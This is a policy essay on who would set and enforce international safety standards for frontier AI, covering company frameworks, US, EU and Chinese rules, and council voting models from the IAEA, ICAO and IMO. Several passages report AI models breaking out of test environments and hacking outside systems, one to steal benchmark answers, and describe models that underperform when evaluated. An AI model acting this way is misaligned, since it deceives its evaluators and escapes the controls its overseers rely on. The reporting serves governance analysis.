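# Who Would Set and Enforce International Safety Standards for Frontier AI

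## What setting a safety standard involves, and where power over it comes from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks, and they are powerful enough to pose serious risks to public safety. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses the term similarly, for models trained on broad data whose capabilities could endanger the public. The category keeps changing, because a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later. Most of the developers are in two countries. In 2024 the United States produced 64.5% of the models that the research group Epoch AI counts as notable and China 24.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than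 100 experts. A frontier state is one whose companies or agencies develop frontier AI.

A safety standard consists of a stated requirement that a developer or state must meet and a way to tell whether it has. "No release until an outside laboratory has tested the model's knowledge of virology" roughly fits this definition, while "Models should be safe" includes no way to check compliance. Standard-setting power is the ability to decide what a standard requires, whom it binds, or whether anyone enforces it.

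The case for international rules starts with the fact that a model built in one country can cause harm in another. People anywhere can use a model over the internet, and a thief can copy it like any other file. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many groups that could never have built a model could run a stolen one. Someone who designs a pathogen with a model's help can release it on another continent. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may fail to manage such risks even inside the country that regulates. Trager and colleagues also worry that governments may weaken their rules to give their own firms a competitive advantage.

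Coordination has drawbacks too. Bengio and colleagues mention constraints on sovereignty, less room for regulatory experiments, and long negotiations among governments with different priorities. These drawbacks seem to weigh more against a common rule on something like privacy, where values differ and each country can live with its own choice, than against a rule on biological weapons, where one lax jurisdiction can expose everybody. Trager and colleagues make roughly the same distinction, with a common minimum for threats to public safety and room for national differences elsewhere.

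### Six decisions inside one rule

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of international security agreements, ends with a list of open problems, including which decisions an international AI institution should make and how it would make them. The question of who should set the standard covers at least six separate decisions: whom the rule covers, what it requires, how to test compliance, who inspects, who declares a violation, and who imposes the penalty.

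The split is easier to see in a hypothetical rule that requires developers to test, before releasing a frontier model, whether it helps people make biological weapons. Companies already do something close to this. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Where such testing is voluntary, the company makes nearly all the decisions, from picking the models and designing the test to interpreting the result and choosing the response, and there may be no penalty for anyone to impose. Bengio and colleagues also found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

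Suppose the rule were international and a conference of member states set its scope. The conference could cover every model trained with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold), or it could describe a class of models in words. A company that downloads somebody else's model and trains it further on virology papers might fall under one definition but not the other. National practice doesn't settle which to use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers middle powers, meaning states without leading frontier developers but with a sizeable market, diplomatic weight or control of a key input. Seventeen of these jurisdictions define which general-purpose models they regulate, and fifteen of those rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. A developer that sells in all seventeen would have to apply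 more than one test to find out whether its model is regulated.

A committee of biologists and AI researchers might then write the requirement. It would have to decide whether "help" means help for a novice or for a trained virologist, and whether to measure that help against no baseline or against what search engines and older models already provide. It would also have to decide whether a bad result blocks the release or only obliges the developer to add safeguards. Trager and colleagues point out that a small number of private organisations hold most of the expertise needed to write technical standards, so the committee would probably rely on the firms whose models it regulates.

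AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and develop methods for doing so, could choose the test. This may be one of the most consequential of the six decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe models that get multiple-choice questions right by using shortcuts and models that underperform when someone evaluates them. They also describe exercises in which experts attack a model, where the findings depend on who takes part, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. An easy test can therefore make a strict requirement ineffective, even if the text of the rule stays the same.

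A developer could inspect itself and report the results, or a national regulator, a private auditor or an international team could do the inspecting. Forestry uses private auditors. More than forty organisations certify firms against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, and a single accreditation body oversees them. Access is difficult for AI because some tests require a view of a model's internal workings, and a frontier state will worry that foreign inspectors might take its companies' secrets home. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that national regulators deal with the firms.

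Suppose the national regulator learns that a developer tested an early version of its model and then released a stronger one. Someone has to judge whether that broke the rule, and this could be the regulator, an international secretariat or the member states by vote. If it did, the home government could fine the company, other governments could ban its products, and a chip-producing state could cut off the company's supply of hardware.

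Civil aviation already divides the work this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards, audits governments and publishes how well each one complies. It does not ground aircraft. As Trager and colleagues describe, the US Federal Aviation Administration decides for itself whether a country's oversight meets ICAO standards, and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if it does not. Britain also made its own decision to stop flights to Sharm el Sheikh in 2015, after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

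Separating these decisions matters because a regime can be effective on one and ineffective on another. Kal Raustiala, in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), discusses the term "sham standards" for international rules too loose and ambiguous to have any effect. Complaints about AI governance also concern different decisions, so a reform could resolve one complaint without resolving another. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) objects that developed countries monopolise "discourse power" and so raise compliance costs for latecomers, which is a complaint about who writes the rules. It also objects that penalties for violations are too light.

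### Formal power and leverage

A state can have power over any of these decisions through formal power or leverage. Formal power is a right that an institution's rules grant, such as a seat on its council, a vote or a veto. Leverage is influence that a state or company has whether or not any rule grants it. It can come from a large market, control of chips, expertise, or the ability to refuse an agreement and go ahead alone. For example, the United States can exclude foreign airlines without needing an ICAO vote to give it that power, and exclusion hurts because so many airlines want to fly there. Similarly, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have used export controls to keep certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China, though no international body assigned them that role.

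Leverage can also become formal power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make the United States and China the first members of the governing council because they matter most to any agreement. States with "specific leverage" over AI may join them later.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that leverage of this kind decides who writes global rules. His *All Politics Is Global* (2007) traces the power of the United States and the European Union over regulation to the size of their internal markets. In a Cato Unbound essay on the book (2007), he calls agreement among the great powers necessary and sufficient for effective governance of any cross-border issue. Whether they agree depends on adjustment costs, meaning what it costs each of them to change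 its existing rules. These costs are high where domestic industries have invested heavily in those rules and cannot easily move into another business.

In the case studies in Cato Unbound, the United States and the EU both wanted stricter standards after the financial crises of the 1990s, and they got them through a small club, the Financial Stability Forum, although developing countries faced high costs. The two powers disagreed on genetically modified crops, neither gave way, and the rest of the world split between two rival sets of rules. Weaker states had some power to block action in bodies with universal membership, but the two powers could bypass those bodies. Drezner writes that they created a separate organisation for internet governance when the International Telecommunication Union looked like an obstacle.

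Drezner's emphasis on large markets probably carries over to frontier AI, though the great powers have changed. His were the United States and the EU. China is now a frontier state, while the EU has the market but not the leading developers. His claim that agreement between the great powers is sufficient is shakier. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which would bring today's dangerous capabilities within reach of many more actors. An agreement between the United States and China could then be enough only if they were also able to get everyone else to follow it. Rival standards are also a worse outcome for AI than for maize, where they are a nuisance to exporters, because a second, laxer rule on testing models for biological-weapons risks leaves much of the danger in place.

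Formal power matters too. In Drezner's own financial case, the United States and the EU had weighted votes in the international financial institutions, but still struggled to manage them because of their strong norms of deciding by consensus, so they went elsewhere. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, argue more generally that institutional rules can balance relations between strong and weak members, and warn against treating such organisations as puppets of the great powers.

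### What a state can get by not needing the agreement

The ability to refuse an agreement is the least visible kind of leverage. A state will sign only if it expects to do at least as well by joining as by staying out, so the better it would do outside, the more the other states must offer to get it to join.

In an invented example, an agreement between states A and B would be worth 10 in total, and without it A would get 4 and B would get 1. That leaves a gain of 5, and an even split of it gives A 6.5 and B 3.5. If A's technology improves so that it would get 6 without an agreement, the gain shrinks to 3 and an even split gives A 7.5 and B 2.5. In general, if the agreement is worth V and the two would get a and b without it, an even split of the gain gives A (V + a − b)/2. A's share rises with its own fallback and falls with B's, even if the voting rules stay the same. In a real negotiation,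 the "share" would be terms, such as inspectors of A's choosing or a scope that spares A's companies.

Lloyd Gruber, another political scientist, added in *Ruling the World* (2000) that A can also make B's fallback worse, which he calls "go-it-alone power". If A and its partners would gain from a regime even without B, they can set it up regardless, and B must then choose between joining and exclusion because the old situation is gone. In the numbers above, exclusion might push B from 1 down to −2. B would then voluntarily accept a deal worth 0 and end up worse off than before anyone proposed the regime. Gruber's evidence comes from European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. In a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2004), he argues more generally that the parties least unhappy without an institution, or able to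 remove the status quo, will almost certainly have more influence over its design. The 2003 working paper of the same title adds that loose treaty terms help to keep the losers inside, since the losers can hope to soften or reinterpret those terms later. If so, some of the vagueness in international standards is a deliberate concession by the winners.

In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance welcomes Gruber's account of why states join international institutions but rejects his explanation of why those institutions have become stronger and more numerous. This dispute matters little here, because the bargaining argument depends only on the account of why states join.

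A country could realistically set AI safety standards on its own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that there is currently no path to a strong international regime and recommends that the United States build domestic rules first, in a form that other countries could adopt later. On the strength of the American position, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and expects signatories' incentives to be sensitive to the size of that lead.

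Two things weaken the leader's go-it-alone power over AI safety. First, such power works best when a regime's benefits go to its members, as with a trade bloc. A safety regime has to change what outsiders do, because an untested model in a non-member state endangers members too. Second, exclusion might persuade a middle power to join if it depends on imported chips and foreign customers, but it is much less likely to work on China, which has its own developers and a huge market.

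Fear can also weaken the leading state's bargaining position. If that state believes an unregulated race could end in catastrophe, its fallback is poor however good its models are, and it has reason to offer other states something in return for taking part. Finke compares this with nuclear weapons, where a strong belief in the danger led governments to accept international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as costly or intrusive. Bargaining power over AI standards thus depends partly on what governments believe about the risk, and those beliefs can change faster than chip supplies or market shares.

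### Which decisions each type of institution would take over

Ho and colleagues describe four types of international AI body. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would pool research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts forty-nine proposals into seven types. Neither paper uses the six decisions, but the functions they list can be roughly matched to them.

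| Type in the seven-part scheme | Nearest of the four models | Decisions that would become international |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI | None directly; its findings inform scope and requirement |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | No close match | Scope and requirement, usually without binding force |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Scope, requirement and often the test; in some versions also inspection of governments and the finding of a violation |
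| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in its monitoring role | Inspection and the finding of a violation; in the strictest versions the penalty |
| Stabilization and emergency response | No close match | None before release; some investigation and warning after an incident |
| International joint research | AI Safety Project | None directly; it supplies test methods. If it held a monopoly on frontier development, all six |
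| Distribution of benefits or access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Part of the penalty, if violators lose access |

The third and fourth rows contain most of the proposals that would bind anyone, and the boundary between them is blurred. Ho and colleagues assign both standard-setting and monitoring to one organisation, but they mark standard-setting as a function that safe development needs and monitoring only as a "maybe". Monitoring can range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, through audits of governments to inspections of large data centres, and they expect consensus to get harder with each step.

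Of the decisions involved in a safety standard, these designs are least likely to give an international body the decision on penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for the enforcement type, can inspect and report violations, but it refers cases to the UN Security Council for any penalty. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would certify countries but leave importing states to close their markets to uncertified ones.

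## Who makes the rules for frontier AI at the end of 2026

No binding global regime covers frontier AI. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a commentary by an Indian defence and technology adviser, describes international governance as a set of OECD principles, UNESCO recommendations, summit declarations and a UN scientific panel, none of which imposes obligations. The rules that developers have to take into account come from the companies themselves, the US government and a few American states, the EU, and China. How much influence these rule-makers have over one another depends partly on who has the hardware.

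### Where the computing power is

The Korea Times' commentary *AI race needs a brake pedal* (September 2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. The American and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's estimate of the performance of AI chip clusters in May 2025. The EU figure seems to come from another source. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart crediting Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the EU below 5%, and the data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) count the EU separately up to the first half of 2025. The familiar split was therefore more than a year old when the commentary appeared.

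Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production records to trace chips, gives a newer and lower estimate of China's share. In its October 2026 count, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Those figures count chips by location, and the shares differ when chips are counted by owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which made up roughly a third of China's total through 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate, so the real share may be nearer 7 or 8%. Chinese developers also rent chips in data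 centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts these rentals at about a fifth of China's supply, and a US rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to restrict them.

A government can send inspectors into any data centre on its soil, but the owner decides who may use the chips and for what. In the United States, location and ownership mostly coincide, so Washington can control the same machines by inspecting the site or by regulating the company. The EU hosts little of this computing capacity, and its companies own little of it. *Tech race*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), counts one European model among the world's 64 best language models, Large 4 from the French company Mistral. The EU's leverage comes mainly from its customers and from Dutch chip-making machines, which made up 21% of China's imports of such equipment in 2024.

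### Company frameworks and the laws modelled on them

A company's safety framework lists the severe risks the company tests its models for and describes what it will do if a test goes badly. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, according to a commentary in The Korea Times by Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect. He complains that the companies share no benchmark and move their thresholds as competition intensifies. Two companies could get the same result from the same virology test, and only one might respond by adding safeguards.

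A case from the summer of 2026 shows how much a company decides under its own framework. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if it reaches the top risk level in its framework, "critical", until it can build better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. The company had deactivated the more capable model, an internal prototype, but outsiders could not make it declare that it had reached the critical level.

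Legislators have borrowed from these frameworks, which makes them more than private promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares nine documents: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments that leading companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks.

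Bills that would have required much more than companies already did have mostly failed. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter bill, S.B. 53. Legislators had added mandatory outside evaluation to S.B. 53 but then removed it, so developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois has kept one in S.B. 315, which suggests that state laws can go beyond industry practice.

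CSIS describes this as coevolution between governments and companies, which seems fair. Legislators have little else to copy when only a few firms have ever tested a frontier model, and Anthropic wrote its proposal expressly to inform legislation. But as a result, a state law can require a developer to have a framework but let the developer decide most of its contents. The laws also apply only to very large harms. The current American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

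### Consent and export controls in Washington

The US federal government relies mainly on AI companies' consent. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House then considered requiring some kind of review before models are released. The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI safety institute, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

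On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed a one-page accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as biological threats and hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews the reports.

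The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the text mentions possibly turning its steps into law over time. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set best practices for the industry. The firms the accord covers will therefore work out together what it requires of them.

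The outside audit is the part most likely to change anything. Eastland describes it as a real shift, because the administration had distrusted the groups best placed to do such work over their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But each company picks its own auditor, and the auditor reports its findings to the company's board. Financial auditors work under much the same arrangement, with the large difference that securities law governs the accounts they audit.

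Export controls have been the main exception to this reliance on consent. On 12 June 2026 the government issued a directive barring non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Nolan reports that both models then went offline entirely for several weeks, perhaps because a company with customers all over the world cannot easily check each user's citizenship. OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged it similarly capable. Nolan describes this period as one of restriction and selective release "with few rules or transparency".

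The June directive hardly counts as a safety standard as defined here, because it stated no requirement, at least publicly, that Anthropic could meet to get its models back. Yet it stopped a frontier model from reaching customers, which no safety framework, state law or European regulation had done to those models. Officials can act quickly when they decide case by case, but other developers can't learn from those decisions what they have to do.

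The United States has refused to share this power. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. ("Superintelligence" is the administration's new official word for AI in general.) He said that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports. In an earlier speech, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, he had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies.

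Kratsios objected to rules made by an international body, not to all rules with international effects. The June directive determined which models people in every other country could use, and their governments had no say in it. A country-by-country system also leaves most countries with little to regulate, since the models, chips and companies are elsewhere. Washington has rejected international rulemaking but not bilateral talks, and it has agreed with Beijing on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

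### The EU's powers and how far it has used them

Unlike the American accord, the EU's AI Act is a law with penalties. Since 2 August 2026 it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

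The law is also broader than any American one. CSIS finds that it covers more models, partly because its compute threshold is lower and partly because the Commission can designate a smaller model directly. It also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that American companies have signed its accompanying code of practice.

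So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Four months is a short time in competition or data-protection enforcement, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of whether the Commission will impose any.

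The dispute that could matter most is over whether the Act covers this kind of testing at all, since some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes it. If they are right, the Commission could fine a company for what a released model does but not act against an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory, even though the unreleased model may well be more dangerous.

American leverage limits the EU as well. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* argues that without more unity among EU members, European AI policy will continue to reflect commitments made to avoid higher US tariffs and export controls, including promises to buy large volumes of American AI chips. A Commission official thinking of restricting an American model has to consider what Washington might do to European carmakers or chip orders. But the developers would lose a great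 many paying customers if they left the European market, and neither side has yet tested how far the other would go.

### China's rules at home and its models abroad

China's approach is state-directed and works sector by sector. A commentary in The Indian Express calls the regulation tight and lists its main instruments as registries where companies file their algorithms with the authorities, rules for generative AI, and compulsory labels on synthetic content. These instruments only partly address the catastrophic risks that American frameworks concentrate on. Labelling a video as AI-generated, for example, does not affect whether the model behind it could help someone make a pathogen.

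Chinese experts do discuss those risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds fixed in advance, where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Western companies' safety frameworks promise something similar. Researchers in Beijing wrote the report with contributions from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and foreign academics. It expressly does not represent any government's position, so it is evidence of what Chinese specialists would accept but only weak evidence of what the Chinese government would.

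China influences other countries largely through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and The Indian Express points out that a regime governing only Western developers would not cover them.

Suppose a hospital group in Nairobi downloads a Chinese model and adapts it. The US accord does not cover the developer, the EU has no jurisdiction over the hospital, and an American directive to switch the model off would have no effect because the copy is on the hospital's own server. China could not recall the copy either. What matters is the testing and safeguards the developer chose before it published the weights. Any state that wants to influence such a model has to do so before publication, and at present only China can.

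### Who controls which decision

At the end of 2026 these actors divide the six decisions behind a safety rule roughly as follows.

| Actor | Decisions it controls in practice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Requirement and test; inspection and the finding of a violation under their own frameworks | Officials can halt a release, and some laws require publication or an audit |
| US federal government | Scope and penalty when it uses export controls; a share of the testing, by agreement | No general law obliges a company to be tested or to meet a requirement |
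| California, New York and Illinois | Scope, and the duty to have and publish a framework | Much of a framework's content stays with the company |
| European Union | Scope and requirement for models on its market; by law also inspection, finding and penalty | It has barely begun to enforce, and depends on American technology |
| China | In principle all six, for developers and services at home | No control over copies of open-weight models abroad |
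| UN bodies | None | They can discuss and assess, and the United States rejects anything further |

Most other states have little to put in such a table. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Without them, a government would probably learn about a dangerous model from news reports. Twenty countries and the EU have signed a call to keep AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but neither frontier state signed it.

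The companies' control over testing is probably the most important factor here. A regulator that can't run its own evaluations has to judge compliance from the developer's results, and a large fine is of limited use against a violation that only the developer can detect. CAISI's agreements and the Commission's power to evaluate models both weaken that control, but the agreements depend on the companies' consent and the Commission's power is a few months old.

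### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Some of the companies that control these decisions now say they want to give up some of that control. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. According to The Korea Times, the essay proposed outside evaluators embedded in companies, capability thresholds and a path to shared standards. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that the risks were "bigger than any one company" and required common global standards for testing, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

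In November, Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation he outlines would require frontier developers to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, and would put evaluators inside their laboratories. It would let the government block a risky training run. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

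David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control over the rules or the regulator meant to restrain it. People who accuse AI companies of this may have either of two worries, which call for conflicting remedies. One is that expensive rules could shut out smaller competitors, which is an argument for lighter regulation. The other is that a company could write weak rules for itself, which is an argument for stricter regulation by somebody else. The experts and former government evaluators in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) seem closer to the second worry, since they thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

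A fixed compliance cost can shut out smaller competitors. A $10 million evaluation hardly matters to a company with $10 billion in revenue but would ruin one with $20 million. But Amodei's plan is for frontier developers, so a start-up far below the frontier would presumably be exempt. The waiting period is also an odd request from a market leader, because it would delay whoever had just built the strongest model and give everyone behind time to catch up. A cynic could answer that a leader afraid of being overtaken might welcome a rule that also slows every rival's best model. Much would depend on where the thresholds are and who can change them.

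Amodei's proposal is stricter than OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026. OpenAI also wants compulsory government testing of the most capable models before release, and it writes that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company. But under its plan, CAISI would only recommend safeguards and could not block a release. If CAISI failed to finish its evaluation in time, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. Amodei's proposal would take the release decision, which matters most to the company, out of its hands in at least some cases. That makes his proposal harder to describe as self-serving.

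The companies' main defence is that none of them can slow down alone. Nolan reports that experts think a company that did so would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed arrangements that hold them all to the same rules. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected the premise at the Security Council session where Amodei spoke, saying that the race is "the product of choices" that the companies make. That is a good reply to a company using competition as an excuse, but a weaker objection to the proposal for common rules, since Bengio also wants binding rules in place of self-regulation.

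Judging the risk of regulatory capture fairly would require details that an outline doesn't settle, such as who employs the embedded evaluators and who writes the capability thresholds. If former staff of the same few companies fill these roles, the government could have the formal power to block training but still rely on the industry to tell it when to use that power. An American law could hold Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to the same waiting period, but a Chinese developer would have to observe it only if Beijing adopted a similar rule. Miailhe thinks much depends on how Beijing and the Chinese laboratories respond.

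## Council seats and voting rules

A rule that binds both American and Chinese developers needs a body to adopt it, and that body's founding text determines who sits on its council and how many votes a decision takes. Drafters usually start from one vote per state. To give some states more say, they can reserve seats for them, give them more votes, or let them veto decisions. They can also require consensus, which formally gives every member a veto, though Trager and colleagues point out that in practice it tends to favour powerful states.

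Most of the technology regulators compared here favour strong states when allocating council seats but keep votes equal. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the satellite organisation Intelsat, which manage their members' money, weight votes instead. An AI body that only set standards would resemble the regulators, while a jointly owned AI project would resemble the IMF and Intelsat.

### Seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology

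Trager and colleagues say that ten seats on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while *Governing dual-use technologies* gives the number as thirteen. Both numbers come from Article VI of the IAEA Statute. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of source materials such as uranium. The Statute also lists eight regions, and the Board adds the most advanced member from any region that has none of the ten. In practice the ten come from five regions, so the Board adds three more states, for a total of thirteen. If a country from a sixth region entered the top ten, the total would fall to twelve.

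The General Conference, where every member state sits, elects the other 22 governors for two-year terms, mostly by regional allocation. Most elected members have to step down after one term, while the Board can designate the same advanced states year after year. Each governor has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds. If all 35 governors vote, the 13 designated members can't pass anything by themselves, because a majority is 18 votes. They can block a budget if they vote together, because that takes only 12 votes.

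States argued over this arrangement before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the negotiations from 1955 onwards. Belgium, then a major producer of source material, claimed representation as a right, arguing that there would be no agency without the producers. India's delegate answered that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

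The Board has since grown much more slowly than the membership. In 1957 it had 23 seats for about 60 members, and it now has 35 for about 180, so the share of members with a seat has fallen from 38% to 19%. African states and the region called Middle East and South Asia began pressing for more elected seats in 1977 but had made no progress by 1984. That year, after China joined, the Board agreed unanimously and without discussion to recommend an additional designated seat for it. China took the seat the same year, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990. One extra seat for an obvious candidate is easier to agree on than a new division among dozens of states, but the Board still accommodated a powerful newcomer within months while weaker members kept waiting.

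In 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved a Board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members, but the change has not taken effect. Two-thirds of all members must accept it, so the number of acceptances needed rises as new states join. It rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, and Mayhew counts 68 acceptances by then. The General Conference must also confirm, by 90% of those voting, a list that assigns every member to a region. Members have not agreed on a list, partly because Arab states objected to placing Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group. Twelve states still belong to no regional group and therefore can't stand for election to the Board.

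"Most advanced" has also proved hard to measure. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of dividing the seats, including by population, nuclear power development, research capability and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s an expert group mostly agreed on the criteria for designation but could not agree on how to weight them. An AI body would have to make similar choices between measures such as chips, models, researchers and revenue, and the ranking after the first two countries would be much less obvious.

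Under formal rules that assign seats by capability, a state can keep its seat despite bad behaviour. In June 2026 the European Union (2026) told the IAEA Board it was "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate another member's territorial integrity, but acknowledged that the designations followed Article VI. The Board has departed from the capability criterion before. In 1977 it designated Egypt in place of apartheid South Africa, whose nuclear industry was more advanced. An AI council would need to decide in advance whether a frontier state that breaks the safety standard keeps its seat.

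### Elected categories in aviation, shipping and chemicals

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, favours states important to aviation without guaranteeing any of them a Council seat. Under Article 50 of its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, the Assembly of all members elects the Council every three years. The Assembly must give adequate representation to three groups: states of chief importance in air transport, other states that contribute most to facilities for air navigation, and states whose election ensures that every major region is represented. Each Council member has one vote.

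The International Maritime Organization (IMO) uses a similar system for shipping. Its convention provides for a Council of 40 states. Ten come from the states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services and ten from those with the largest interest in seaborne trade. The other twenty are states with special interests in maritime transport or navigation, chosen so that all major regions have seats.

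The members of ICAO and the IMO elect their councils and can vote a powerful state off them. Russia lost its seat on the ICAO Council in 2022 and on the IMO Council in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though it remained a member of both organizations. It kept its designated seat on the IAEA Board. A frontier state deciding whether to join an AI body would therefore have less assurance of keeping an elected seat than a designated one.

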